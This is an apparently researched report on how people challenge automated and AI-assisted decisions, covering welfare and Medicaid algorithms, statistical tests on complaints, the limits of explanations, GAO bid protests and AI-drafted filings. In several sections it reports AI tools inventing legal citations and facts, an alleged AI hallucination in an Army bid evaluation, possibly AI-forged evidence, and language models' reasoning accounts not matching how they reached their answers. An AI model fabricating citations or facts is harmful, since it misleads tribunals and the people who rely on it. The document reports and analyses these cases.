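Appealing didn't necessarily protect people. In December 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested on time through its website, and the agency sent the protest to the state's hearing office, which sent it back. The agency seized his tax refund in June 2015, accepted in September that he had been eligible all along, and later returned the money. Another man, Teddy Broe, missed his chance to protest because, he said, the agency's messages hadn't reached him. The Michigan Supreme Court describes both cases in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

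The two men sued on behalf of everyone in the same position. In 2019 the state's highest court let the case continue, but only for people whose money the state had first taken on or after March 9, 2015. In July 2022 the court held that they could seek damages, because no other remedy was adequate. The state announced a settlement that October, seven years after the suit began (State of Michigan, 2022). A court approved it in January 2024. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the settlement was $20 million for about 3,000 people.

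The agency's own review reached far more people than the lawsuit did, and sooner. It led to refunds of more than $20.8 million, and nobody had to appeal to benefit. But the agency carried it out only after sustained outside pressure. US Representative Sander Levin had demanded that it recheck every case, and Bridge Michigan credits Steve Gray, an advocate for claimants who later became the agency's director, with exposing the false findings. State of Michigan (2017) describes a separate agreement over the computer-made findings, in which the agency said it would keep delaying collection while a person's appeal was pending, much as the automatic stay delays a contract.

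### Challenges that ended a system

Arkansas had a similar dispute, but the challengers there ended the program. In 2016, the state began using a scoring tool called RUGs to decide how many hours of home care disabled and elderly people on Medicaid would get. Nearly half had their care cut sharply. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) reports that patients and legal aid groups sued and obtained evidence that the tool assigned too few hours and ignored some medical conditions. A federal court found that the state had violated due process, and a state lawsuit invalidated the algorithm. Arkansas replaced it in 2019 and agreed in 2023 to pay damages and explain future cuts in detail.

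The Arkansas Supreme Court rejected the state's argument that patients must go through its administrative appeals before suing. If the state had won that point, officials could have kept settling patients' hours one case at a time. In their lawsuits, patients instead challenged whether the state could use the tool at all.

British students won much faster. In August 2020, with exams cancelled because of the pandemic, an algorithm downgraded nearly 40% of A-level grades, the results that decide university places. The government withdrew the algorithm within days and used teachers' assessments instead. Everyone received their grades at the same time, so students could compare them and immediately see that the problem was widespread. People who received a Robodebt notice mostly dealt with it alone, and many may have assumed they had made a mistake on a form.

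These systems all applied rules and formulas that people had written, so none was AI in the modern sense. The central step in Robodebt was a division. A fixed rule applies the same way to similar files, so one well-argued case can reveal the error in all of them. A model that learns from data may have no single faulty line, only a tendency to refuse one kind of person too often, which no individual case can prove.

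### How organisations resist

Pi and colleagues studied 43 disputes over algorithms and AI, including the Arkansas and A-level cases. They found the disputes in news reports, earlier research and a public database of AI incidents, so the sample favours those that attracted attention. The cases show how challenges proceed, but they can't be used to estimate how often challenges succeed.

According to the study's table, people harmed by a system took part in 26 of the 43 disputes but acted without organised help in only two. Campaign groups, unions, professional bodies or regulators joined the rest. A dispute often began with one bad result, such as a refusal of care, and widened into a challenge to the system's design or how the organisation had introduced the system. Challengers wanted money, restored benefits, changes to the software, or an end to its use.

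Organisations usually fought the challenges. Some blamed another party. Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, argued that only the employers who used it were responsible, but a court rejected that argument. Others denied the harm or played it down. Arkansas officials pointed to patients whose hours of care had gone up and defended the tool as more objective than human assessors. The British prime minister called the A-level results "robust". Idaho claimed that its formula for Medicaid budgets was a trade secret.

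Organisations can also protect the system by conceding only individual cases. Arkansas, for example, made exceptions for individual patients while resisting wider changes. An exception helps the patient who receives it, but it removes the person with the best evidence from the dispute and produces no ruling that others could use. Corrective action in a bid protest has the same drawback, although it usually reopens the whole competition.

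A court victory may not fix the fault either. Patients sued Idaho in 2012, and a 2017 settlement required the state to replace its budget tool. In March 2025 a court held the state's health department in contempt for its delays and appointed an official to supervise the work, which was still unfinished in 2026.

Four disputes ended within a year, including the one over A-levels. In each, the harm was immediate, people could trace it to a particular decision, and the organisation had an easy alternative. Pi and colleagues conclude that strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another, so a large coalition will achieve little if no court or regulator can enforce its demands. That is plausible, although 43 hand-picked cases can't show the separate effect of each condition.

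### From one ruling to every similar case

Publishing the rulings would have made Robodebt harder to sustain. A recipient's lawyer could have cited Carney's decision, as bidders can cite GAO's, and a journalist could have counted the cases the government lost. Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's replacement publish first-level welfare decisions that settle important legal questions. It also recommended that the department identify such rulings and bring them to senior officials, and that a public body audit automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted the inquiry's recommendations, at least in principle.

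But publication would not have obliged anyone to follow the rulings. Tribunal members could disagree with one another, and the department took advantage of that. Under the 2024 law that created the new tribunal, its president can send an important case to a panel of senior members, whose decision other members must take into account in similar cases. The agency must attend the hearing, which it did not do in Carney's case. Kyrou expects that an agency would in effect have to comply with the panel's decision or appeal to a court.

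The president must also tell ministers and agencies about systemic faults that show up in the tribunal's cases, and report each year on the work of finding them. This makes someone responsible for keeping count of the faults. The duty matters because, as Kyrou acknowledges, an agency could still avoid a panel ruling by settling with the applicant, and the president could report the fault even then.

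Kyrou is confident that these measures would have stopped Robodebt, probably in 2017. They would certainly have made the rulings hard to hide. But they depend on ministers acting on a warning, and the Robodebt department had ignored its own lawyers. Unlike Michigan's review, they also don't automatically reopen the cases of people who never appealed. Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that a credible review needs "remedies that fix both outcomes and rules". If a system has already made thousands of decisions, the review also needs a way to correct the old ones.

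### Turning complaints into statistics

Some faults are visible only across many cases. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority looked for errors in childcare benefits with an algorithm that treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. A parent who received a demand for repayment was unlikely to discover from their own file that nationality had counted against them, but someone comparing thousands of demands could have seen it.

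*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) observes that many complaint systems never combine their reports in this way, and seem to have had little impact beyond the individual reports. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) describe a way to combine them in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*. Their method looks for groups that a system harms unusually often, using only the complaints and some basic facts about everyone the system dealt with.

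Suppose a lender's model handles 10,000 applications, and 1,000 of them come from people under 25. The group's base rate is then 10%. If the model treats everyone alike and everyone is equally ready to complain, about 10% of complaints should come from under-25s. A regulator has received 200 complaints, and 40 of them are from this group, which is 20%, or twice the expected share.

A group's share of complaints can double by chance when there are only a few complaints. If a group normally files 10% of complaints, there is about a one-in-four chance that it will file at least two out of 10, but almost no chance that it will file at least 40 out of 200. However, a regulator who checks dozens of groups after every complaint has many opportunities to get a false alarm. Dai and colleagues therefore use a sequential test, which remains valid however often someone checks the results.

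One version works like a bet. Suppose the regulator wants an alarm if the group's true share of complaints is above 15%, or 1.5 times its base rate. It starts with an imaginary $1. Each complaint from someone under 25 multiplies the fund by 1.425, and each complaint from anybody else multiplies it by 0.925. If the true share is exactly 15%, the gains and losses balance on average:

0.15 × 1.425 + 0.85 × 0.925 = 1

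In that case, the chance that the fund will ever reach $10 is at most 10%, so the regulator can set its alarm at $10. If it's watching 29 groups, it has to set the alarm at $290 for each one to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 10%. With 40 complaints out of 200, the fund holds only about $5.40, so the regulator has to wait. If the proportion holds, the fund will pass $4,000 by the thousandth complaint. The real method is faster because it adjusts the size of the bet as complaints arrive.

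### More harm, or more complaining?

An alarm shows that a group files more than its share of complaints, but not why. The table gives three situations that would each produce the lender's 40 complaints from under-25s and 160 from everyone else, assuming for simplicity that only wrongly refused people complain.

| | Under-25s wrongly refused | Share of them who complain | Others wrongly refused | Share of them who complain | Under-25s' risk compared with average |
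|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model | 100 of 1,000 | 40% | 400 of 9,000 | 40% | 2 times |
| Readier to complain | 50 of 1,000 | 80% | 450 of 9,000 | 36% | The same |
| Some of both | 80 of 1,000 | 50% | 420 of 9,000 | 38% | 1.6 times |

Dai and colleagues express this as a rule. Let β be the group's share of complaints divided by its base rate, which is 2 here. Let *b* be the highest plausible ratio of the group's complaint rate per wrongful refusal to the average rate. The group's risk of harm is then at least β/*b* times the average. On average, 40% of wrongly refused applicants complain. If 50% of wrongly refused under-25s do, *b* is 1.25 and their risk is 2/1.25, or 1.6, times the average. A share of complaints that is twice the base rate is evidence of a fault as long as *b* is below 2.

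The regulator can't estimate *b* from the complaints, so it has to use another source, perhaps a survey or a random audit. A group whose members share an active online forum, for instance, might easily be twice as likely to complain as others.

The opposite mistake, missing a real fault, is less visible. If the model wrongly refused under-25s at twice the average rate but they were half as likely to complain, they would file exactly 10% of complaints and the test would raise no alarm. People on low incomes are less likely to know that they can challenge a decision, so this test could easily miss a fault that harms them.

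### Results on vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues first tried the method on reports to VAERS, the US database of health problems after vaccination. They ran the betting test on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccines, in the order the reports had arrived. They estimated each group's base rate from vaccination figures. With the alarm set at double the base rate, the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on May 8. Later studies confirmed that young men were the most affected.

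That is an impressive result from so few reports, but the researchers knew in advance which illness to look for. Myocarditis is also easier to recognise than an unfair loan refusal, because a doctor can diagnose it without comparing the patient with others.

The mortgage test was harder. It used real 2019 data from three large US lenders and divided applicants into 115 groups by age, sex and race. Nobody had collected complaints, so Dai and colleagues simulated them. They looked for cases where a lender harmed an applicant by refusing them despite healthy finances, measured by debt relative to income. These applicants were the most likely to complain in one simulation and the least likely in another.

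With the alarm set at 1.2 times the base rate, the betting test needed about 400 to 640 complaints on average. The first groups it flagged had suffered this kind of refusal at about 1.7 times the average rate, even when the wrong people did most of the complaining. With the alarm set at 1.8 times the base rate, the test needed about 4,600 to 16,400. A quicker version was less reliable. In one setting, the first groups it flagged had an average risk only 5% above normal.

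Even a correct alarm in the mortgage test wouldn't prove discrimination. The measure counts refusals of financially healthy applicants as a share of everyone in the group. A group with a larger share of healthy applicants will therefore tend to score higher on it, even if the lender treats all healthy applicants alike. An investigator would have to compare similar applicants before blaming the model.

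The method also compares groups, so it would miss a fault that harmed everyone equally. It can compare only groups that the data identify, so a lender would have to disclose who had applied, and the complaint form would have to ask for the same details. VAERS reports don't include race or ethnicity, so Dai and colleagues couldn't test whether the risk of myocarditis differed by either.

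## What must a person see to prove that an AI decision was wrong?

A regulator can compare thousands of complaints to find a faulty model, but someone challenging a single decision usually has only the result and the organisation's explanation of it. The explanation lists the factors that led to the result but doesn't show whether the result was correct. The woman whose lender had the wrong income on file could spot the mistake because she knew what she earned. If the lender had recorded her income correctly but its model had misjudged the risk of lending to people like her, being told that her income was too low would not have helped her find the error.

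### When is a decision wrong?

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, formally define a contestable decision in terms of the organisation's own aims. Suppose a lender wants to approve anyone with more than an 80% chance of repaying. Let *p*(*x*) be the true chance of repayment for people with circumstances *x*, and τ the threshold, here 0.8. The lender should approve an applicant if *p*(*x*) > τ. But it doesn't know *p*, and its file may be wrong about *x*. In practice it approves if *p̂*(*x̃*) > τ, where *p̂* is its model's estimate of *p* and *x̃* is the circumstances recorded in the file.

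If the two tests give different answers, the decision is "epistemically contestable", meaning that the lender misjudged what the facts warranted. It is "normatively contestable" if the lender misjudged what would actually happen. Suppose a lender correctly applies its rule and refuses an applicant who has a 70% chance of repaying and would in fact have repaid. She can contest the refusal only in the second sense, and she will struggle to prove her case because nobody can observe whether she would have repaid a loan she never received.

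The definition doesn't cover objections to the lender's aims, so an applicant who thinks that an 80% threshold is too strict, or that the model discriminates, needs a different argument.

### What common explanations can prove

Some scholars hope that people can find a model's mistakes by checking explanations of its decisions against common sense. For example, if a model would have approved a rejected applicant had she asked for a larger loan, the model seems to be flawed. Freiesleben and colleagues examined three popular explanation methods, each paired with a common-sense rule whose violation it might reveal.

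| Method | What it provides | Common-sense rule |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | A small change that would have reversed the decision | Nearly identical people should get the same decision |
| LIME | An estimate of whether each factor raises or lowers the model's score for similar cases | A higher income shouldn't count against an applicant |
| Anchors | A set of facts that is nearly always enough to produce the decision | Some facts should be enough for the opposite decision |

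They proved that even if the common-sense rule is right, a model that breaks it must be wrong somewhere near the applicant's case but may still be right about the applicant.

A simplified version of their counterexample shows why. Each applicant has a number between 0 and 1 equal to their true chance of repaying, and the lender wants to approve everyone above 0.5. Its faulty model approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. The model refuses an applicant at 0.20, who learns that it would have approved her at 0.26. Treating two such similar people differently is a mistake, but the mistake is approving the person at 0.26, and the applicant at 0.20 was correctly refused.

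A LIME explanation proves even less. In the same example, it would indicate that around 0.6 a higher number lowers the model's score, which is backwards. But the model correctly approves everyone between 0.5 and 0.7.

Freiesleben and colleagues also found such conflicts in a German dataset of 1,000 borrowers. One model refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. The model was deliberately overcomplicated and judged 68% of test cases correctly. Approving everybody would have been slightly more accurate, since 70% of the borrowers were good risks. The example shows that absurd results can occur, but not how often lenders' models produce them.

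### Evidence that could overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose giving people three other kinds of evidence. The simplest is evidence that the file is wrong. The woman with the payslip can show that her income is $36,000, and if the lender lets her run the corrected figure through its model, she can show that the correction changes the result. This proves her case only if the model is right about people who earn $36,000, but the lender can hardly argue that its own model is wrong.

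A person may also have relevant evidence that the model never considered. A student accused of cheating might produce early drafts and a version history. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal model makes no more mistakes on average when it has extra information. This result supports considering the student's evidence less than it seems to, because the student chooses what to submit and will leave out anything incriminating. The school also has no model for weighing drafts, so the student must persuade a person that they matter.

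One proposal is to show people whether equally accurate models disagree about them. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random starting point. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but reach different decisions about the same person. Suppose a lender trains 100 such models, and 70 would refuse an applicant while 30 would approve her. Either the 70 or the 30 are wrong about her, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong.

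But this doesn't show which side is right. The lender could reply that most of its models agreed with the refusal. A 70–30 split therefore seems like a good reason for a human to review the decision, but not for reversing it automatically.

### Counterfactuals and discrimination

Huang and Grote are more hopeful about counterfactual explanations in cases of discrimination. If a hiring model would have given a man an interview had he been white, with everything else the same, he has strong grounds for a review. His complaint is about how the model treated him, so he doesn't need to prove that he was the best candidate. This is consistent with the proofs by Freiesleben and colleagues, who set discrimination aside and asked what would justify a reversal rather than a review.

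A less direct case needs more evidence. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was turned down for service jobs by employers that used personality tests. A counterfactual could show that a better test result would have got him an interview. He would still have to show that his illness lowered the result and had little bearing on the work. He had reports from earlier jobs that supported him on the second point, but another applicant with the same result might have none.

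The organisation usually chooses which counterfactual to provide, and it has a motive to choose one that is harmless to itself. It could tell Behm that he would have got an interview if he had a PhD, which might be true but wouldn't help him. Requiring every relevant counterfactual soon becomes impractical, because characteristics have to be tested in combination. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept her if both were changed. Testing each characteristic separately would miss this. With five characteristics and one alternative for each, there are 31 combinations to test.

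Counterfactuals are also an inefficient way to find bad data. Huang and Grote imagine a bank refusing Aisha a mortgage because an outdated record makes her debts look too large for her income. A counterfactual would reveal the error only if it happened to mention her debt-to-income ratio and gave a threshold she already met. Showing her the record would be easier and more reliable.

In another example, a model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and would not have done so if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain little iron, so the pattern is sensible. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. The counterfactual is a clue that the prediction doesn't fit him, but he needs medical knowledge to recognise it.

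### A right to test the system

People could test the system themselves instead of relying on the explanation the organisation chooses to give. Huang and Grote support a limited number of tests, and *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) sets out a detailed version. Someone who received an adverse decision would have 30 days to request access to the model that made it. They could then submit up to 50 altered versions of their application and see the score for each, but not the model's code or training data.

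Suppose the woman's lender corrects her income but still refuses her, because she scored 0.55 and needed 0.60. Her application listed her pay as $18 an hour. When she enters the same pay as $36,000 a year, her score rises to 0.63. Under Stewart's proposal, that difference would entitle her to an appeal, and the lender would have to justify it. The lender might argue that hourly workers have less reliable incomes, and an adjudicator would decide whether that was a good enough reason.

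A smaller change could also justify an appeal if, for instance, it moved an applicant more than 15 percentile points in the ranking. Stewart chose that figure partly because informal tests suggested that trivial rewording can move a score by two to five points. If the organisation had deleted the model, the reviewer would presume in the applicant's favour.

Stewart also examined 168 legal disputes over algorithms. In the disputes that had ended, challengers who obtained evidence about the system succeeded 93% of the time, compared with one in 11 of the others. Four challengers received a detailed explanation but no evidence about the system, and all four lost.

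Stewart acknowledges that these figures don't show that access causes success. Lawyers avoid cases they can't prove, and a strong case may make it easier to obtain evidence. The coding also has weaknesses. A single researcher classified every case, and the tables give both 11 and 13 as the number of finished cases that lacked access. The figures support only the claim that people rarely win in court without seeing how a system behaved.

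### Gaming, privacy and trade secrets

Applicants might use the tests to learn how to cheat. Stewart replies that 50 tests are too few to map a complicated model. But they are more than enough to find a single cut-off. If the model approves people above some income between $20,000 and $84,000, an applicant can find the figure to the nearest $1,000 in six tests by halving the range each time. That does little harm if the lender checks payslips, but more if it relies on what applicants say. Huang and Grote add that people already well off may be best placed to exploit what they learn, which could widen inequality.

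The organisation could also cheat by giving harmless answers to tests while treating real applicants differently. Stewart suggests that regulators run unannounced checks to catch this.

The tests could also threaten trade secrets and privacy, because someone with enough answers might reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information. Methods of protecting privacy require a limit on the number of tests, but a lower limit makes an honest applicant less likely to find the fault. For fraud detection, where criminals would gain the most, Stewart would let only licensed representatives use the system on people's behalf.

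Most people would also need help deciding what to test. Huang and Grote suggest getting it from case workers who know the law and the type of decision. Stewart suggests a standard set of tests that runs automatically, followed by a report in plain language. Standard tests would be more practical than expecting every refused applicant to design their own, though they would miss unusual problems like Yaojun's.

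### Designing systems for challenge

Developers can provide stored model versions and automatic tests most easily if they plan for them from the start. Such planning is one aim of research on contestability by design, including the work of Alfrink and colleagues described earlier. Algocate, a tool by Henin and Le Métayer, is a more specialised example. It compares a decision with stated rules to generate evidence for and against the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues think it would be hard to use in practice because someone must first write out all the rules and rank the strength of possible arguments.

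No field trial seems to have shown that any of these designs helps people get wrong decisions reversed. Stewart's testing system is a proposal, and the work by Freiesleben and colleagues consists of proofs and examples from one dataset, without any applicants. The experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues tested appeal designs on people, but it measured their sense of fairness, not how many mistakes they got corrected. A useful trial would include some decisions that researchers knew to be wrong and measure how many of those decisions people got reversed.

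### Trax and the mistaken weakness

A dispute over an Army contract shows how hard it can be to prove an AI error even with access to the agency's files. Trax International bid to provide engineering support at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico but lost to the existing contractor, Southwest Range Services, whose price was $29.4 million higher (GAO, *TRAX International Corporation*, 2026).

| | Trax | Southwest Range |
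|---|---|---|
| Price | $420.0 million | $449.4 million |
| Management and staffing | 1 significant strength, 2 strengths | 2 significant strengths, 4 strengths |
| Continuity of operations | 2 strengths, 1 weakness | 3 significant strengths |

The evaluators assigned Trax a weakness for planning to reorganise the existing staff by "mirroring" the range's own structure. Trax objected that its proposal mentioned mirroring only once, in a different section, and the Army conceded the error.

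GAO nevertheless denied the protest on May 14, 2026, because it found no prejudice. The official who chose the winner had listed the weakness but hadn't mentioned it when explaining why Southwest Range was better. The mistake also concerned the less important of the two technical categories. Even without the weakness, Southwest Range would have had nine strengths to Trax's five.

GAO's decision never mentions AI. Trax made the allegation about AI in late July, when it sued in the Court of Federal Claims. According to Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award*, Trax called the weakness a "classic AI hallucination" that none of the evaluators had checked. It also alleged that the tool had made other mistakes, and that the Army's records didn't show whether a person or AI had identified Southwest Range's strengths. The Army declined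 to comment. No ruling on the lawsuit seems to be public yet.

The mistaken weakness alone is poor evidence of AI use, since a tired evaluator could also have remembered a phrase from one section and attached it to another. But the source of the mistake matters because GAO treated it as an isolated error. If a tool invented the criticism and nobody checked it, other findings may be unreliable too, and removing one weakness wouldn't correct the comparison.

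GAO checked some of the findings in Southwest Range's favour. For example, the Army had praised the company for planning to keep all the existing staff, and GAO found that plan in the proposal. This makes it less likely that a tool invented the winner's strengths. A tool could still have overlooked strengths in Trax's proposal, although Trax's lawyers could have looked for those themselves.

### Salient CRGT

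Another company, Salient CRGT, had already alleged at GAO that an agency improperly used AI instead of employees to evaluate bids. Salient had offered $550 million for technology work at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency and lost to Omni Fed, which won a $472 million order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Omni Fed to Proceed With $472 Million IT Order From DOD Agency* (2026).

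GAO's docket page, *Salient CRGT, Inc. (HS002125QE008)* (2026), lists the protest as denied. Washington Technology reports that GAO dismissed the AI allegations as abandoned. The case therefore doesn't settle whether agencies may use AI in this way or what they must disclose about it.

Bidders may find such claims hard to prove for some time. David Timm, a lawyer quoted in Washington Technology, warns that few civilian agencies report AI used in bid evaluation as "high-impact", the category that brings federal safeguards. The Defense Department has disclosed in several recent solicitations that AI helps with its evaluations, but a general notice doesn't show which findings came from AI. Federal News Network reports that the Trax lawsuit could influence how agencies document AI's role in evaluations.

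### The records an AI-assisted decision should leave

Both the refused borrower and Trax would need to trace a decision from the original information to the final choice. The table lists the records that would make this possible.

| Record | What the borrower could check | What Trax could check |
|---|---|---|
| The information given to the system | Whether the lender used the right income | Whether the tool had the whole proposal |
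| The model version, settings and instructions | Whether the same model would approve the corrected file | Whether the tool produces the same criticism again |
| The original output and its sources | How close the score was to the threshold | Which page the criticism came from |
| Who reviewed the output, when, and what they changed | Whether anyone looked at the file | Whether an evaluator read that page |
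| The reasons for the final decision | Whether the lender relied on the score | Whether the weakness affected the choice |

In the Trax case, GAO had the official's reasons and relied largely on them to decide the question of prejudice. But if Trax's complaint is right, nothing in the record showed which findings a person had made.

Saving a language model's own account of its reasoning would not fill that gap. PubKGroup's *The Government Is Evaluating Bids with LLMs* cites studies that found these accounts don't necessarily match how the model reached its answer. It argues that they probably can't replace the documented, independent judgement that purchasing rules require of officials.

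An agency can lose a protest because of poor records, whether or not it used AI. In *Amentum Technology Inc.; SOS International LLC* (January 2026), GAO sustained protests by two companies over an intelligence support order for US Central Command. SmallGovCon's *GAO Sustains Protest Due to Agency’s Inadequate Documentation and Unequal Evaluation* attributes the result partly to inadequate documentation. An agency that can't show who made a finding, or why, risks the same outcome.

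A note that an employee "reviewed" an AI finding would be weak evidence unless it also showed what the employee did, as the allegations about Cigna's batch-signed refusals suggest. Recording when the reviewer opened the source document and when they approved the finding would at least reveal reviews that were too short to be genuine.

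## What changes when AI writes the challenges and helps to decide them?

Writing a protest or an appeal used to take legal knowledge, money or a lot of patience. Chatbots have made it much easier, but some of what they write is false. GAO first warned protesters about this in May 2025, after one protester cited GAO decisions that didn't exist.

### Protests that cite invented decisions

Raven Investigations, a small company, protested an order that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement had given another firm without competition. GAO couldn't find some of the decisions Raven cited, or the passages it claimed to quote. Raven's representative, who wasn't a lawyer, said he had relied partly on AI-assisted tools. GAO imposed no penalty because the agency had already ended the order, but it warned Raven and all future protesters that citing invented decisions could lead to sanctions (*Raven Investigations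 & Security Consulting, LLC*, 2025).

Oready, a small business in Las Vegas, received a similar warning on June 5, 2025, after protesting the staffing requirements in a contract for a school counsellor. Later that month it filed three more protests, over contracts for two therapists and a psychologist, and these also contained false citations. GAO dismissed all three on September 25 as an abuse of its process.

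GAO's *Oready, LLC* (2025) describes several kinds of false citation in Oready's protests. Some of the cited decisions didn't exist. Other citations paired one company's name with the file number of another company's case. Oready also misdescribed real decisions. It claimed that one protester had won a case about letters of intent, but that protester had lost, and the decision didn't mention such letters. Oready denied using AI and blamed manual research under tight deadlines. GAO found this unconvincing, but it dismissed the protests because Oready had repeatedly failed to check its citations, whatever tool it had used.

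Oready's arguments may have had some merit. It had protested the counsellor contract twice, and the agency took corrective action both times, despite the false citations. The three dismissed protests made similar complaints, for instance that bidders had to obtain signed commitments from people they didn't yet employ. GAO never decided whether those complaints were right.

The law firm Burr & Forman's review of 2025, *Gen-AI Misuse in Procurement Litigation*, counted filings in federal contract disputes that showed signs of careless AI use, mainly invented citations.

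| Forum | Filings | Decisions | Warnings | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | 23 | 12 | 10 | 1 |
| Court of Federal Claims | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Civilian Board of Contract Appeals | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Small Business Administration's appeals office | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 31 | 20 | 15 | 2 |

These forums handle about 3,600 disputes a year, so the 31 filings were less than 1% of the total. The real number is probably higher, because GAO doesn't publish most of its dismissals. The count also omits competent uses of AI, which leave no obvious trace.

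In 19 of the 20 decisions, the company or person had no lawyer. In the other, a law firm admitted using AI, and the Armed Services Board struck its brief because more than 70% of the citations were inaccurate.

Burr & Forman note that GAO denied or dismissed all 12 protests in its column of decisions. But the 12 include Raven's protest and Oready's two over the counsellor, which GAO dismissed only because the agencies had already changed course.

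### False facts are harder to check

GAO continued to find false citations in 2026, but usually only warned the protester. In January, it traced one of Bramstedt Surgical's citations to a file number that seemed to belong to a 1994 report on energy policy. In June, a janitorial company apologised after citing four decisions GAO couldn't locate, according to Bloomberg Government's *Janitor Firm Loses Protest of VA Procurement, Ducks AI Sanction* (2026).

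The JAAW Group's protest in July had a more basic problem, in that its factual claims were wrong. JAAW led a joint venture bidding for a place on Army contracts worth up to $50 billion. The Army's website rejected JAAW's files, which JAAW blamed on conflicting instructions for naming them. But JAAW's own screenshots showed that the instructions were consistent and that it hadn't followed them. It had also misspelled the joint venture's name in some file names. GAO's decision, *The JAAW Group, LLC* (2026), explains that one of the five decisions JAAW cited didn't exist and another was irrelevant. GAO dismissed the protest because of the factual errors, and again gave only a warning about the citations.

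A month later, GAO cited the Oready ruling in dismissing a protest from another bidder for the same contracts. It found that the protest was an abuse of its process. The bidder had claimed that it spent two hours trying to upload its proposal before the noon deadline, but Army computer logs showed that it first tried to get into its account at 12:58 p.m. GAO's decision, *Aim for AdVantage, LLC* (2026), doesn't mention AI.

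Software can quickly check whether a cited decision exists, so invented citations should become easier to catch. Factual claims take more work to check, and the Army had to search its account logs to disprove the bidder's story. *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents* (Robles, 2026) reports an appeals board's finding that a contractor may have used AI to fake evidence. A reviewer can't detect a well-made forgery just by reading it, so if forgeries became easy to make, even genuine documents would be less useful to the people who submit them.

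### Where complaints have surged

Protest filings at GAO fell in fiscal 2025, so AI doesn't seem to have caused a surge there. But several bodies that take complaints from the general public have had large increases. The table draws on Gadens' *The impact of generative AI on the Fair Work Commission*, European Ombudsman (2026), Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints* and Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia’s financial complaints system*.

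| Body | Claims or complaints | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal | 44,075 in the year to June 2025 | Up from just over 30,000 a year until 2023 |
| European Ombudsman | 3,490 in 2025 | Up 54% |
| European Data Protection Supervisor, complaints about companies, national authorities and international organisations | 2,725 in 2025 | 4.9 times the 2024 number |
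| Australian Financial Complaints Authority | More than 30,000 in the first quarter of 2026 | Up 23% in a year |

All four bodies link AI to their growing caseloads, but none of these figures separates AI's effect from other causes. *Drowning in dismissal claims* (Shannon and Rothfield, 2026) reports a preliminary Fair Work Commission finding that 40% to 50% of applicants in dismissal and related disputes use AI to prepare their claims, but many of them might have filed without it.

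The Commission has also estimated the share of dismissed workers who bring a claim. Dynamic Business reports that it rose from 75.6% in the year to February 2024 to 84.4% a year later. The increase may be real, but both percentages look far too high. The Commission receives about 25,000 to 29,000 dismissal claims a year, so a rate of 84.4% would imply only about 30,000 to 34,000 dismissals a year in all of Australia.

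The mix of claims has changed too. Workers need a minimum period of service to claim unfair dismissal, but not to bring a "general protections" claim, which alleges that an employer acted for an unlawful reason such as discrimination. Between the April to June and October to December quarters of 2025, unfair dismissal claims to the Fair Work Commission rose 11%, from 4,374 to 4,841, while general protections claims over dismissals rose 31%, from 1,790 to 2,351. The Commission's president, Justice Adam Hatcher, says most of these general protections claims come from people who haven't worked long enough to claim unfair dismissal. AI may be helping some of them present an ineligible claim as an eligible one, though it may also be helping people learn about a right they have.

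### What people gain from cheaper challenges

Hatcher considers it a win for access to justice when AI tells someone that they can make a claim and have 21 days to do so. But iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings* reports that he is concerned that AI also invents facts to support weak cases and writes appeals with many grounds, all of which the Commission must address. Weak cases have become harder to identify and dispose of quickly.

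Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* (2026) tells public agencies that AI can help vulnerable people put a complaint into words. Harris (2026), in *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints*, describes similar benefits at the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, especially for people with language difficulties or neurodevelopmental conditions. In a small sample of cases, up to a third of the replies to the service's initial assessments seemed to be written largely by AI. Some were useful, but others took caseworkers a long time to check. In extreme cases, paid representatives answered a six-page provisional decision with more than 200 pages.

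The European Ombudsman's figures give a rough idea of how many of the extra complaints are useful. The Ombudsman received 1,226 more complaints in 2025 than in 2024 and opened 77 more inquiries, or about six for every 100 extra complaints, compared with 18 per 100 complaints in 2024. Many of the extra complaints were probably weak or outside its powers, although the small office may also have lacked the staff to open more inquiries. Even so, some of the 77 additional inquiries might not have happened if AI hadn't directed people to the office.

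Health insurance has more room for useful appeals, because patients and doctors contest so few refusals. If a tool cut the cost of an appeal from $100 to $10, appealing would be worthwhile for treatments worth as little as about $12, rather than $125 as in the earlier example. An 80% success rate among the tool's users would not show that it helps, because 81% of Medicare Advantage appeals already succeeded in 2024. A better test would be to offer the tool to a random half of refused patients and compare how many in each half eventually got their treatment.

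### Staffing for a higher contest rate

Suppose an agency refuses 200,000 applications a year and each review takes two hours. If 1% of the people refused contest the decision, the reviews take 4,000 hours, the work of 2.5 full-time staff at 1,600 hours a year each. If 20% contest, the reviews take 80,000 hours, or 50 staff.

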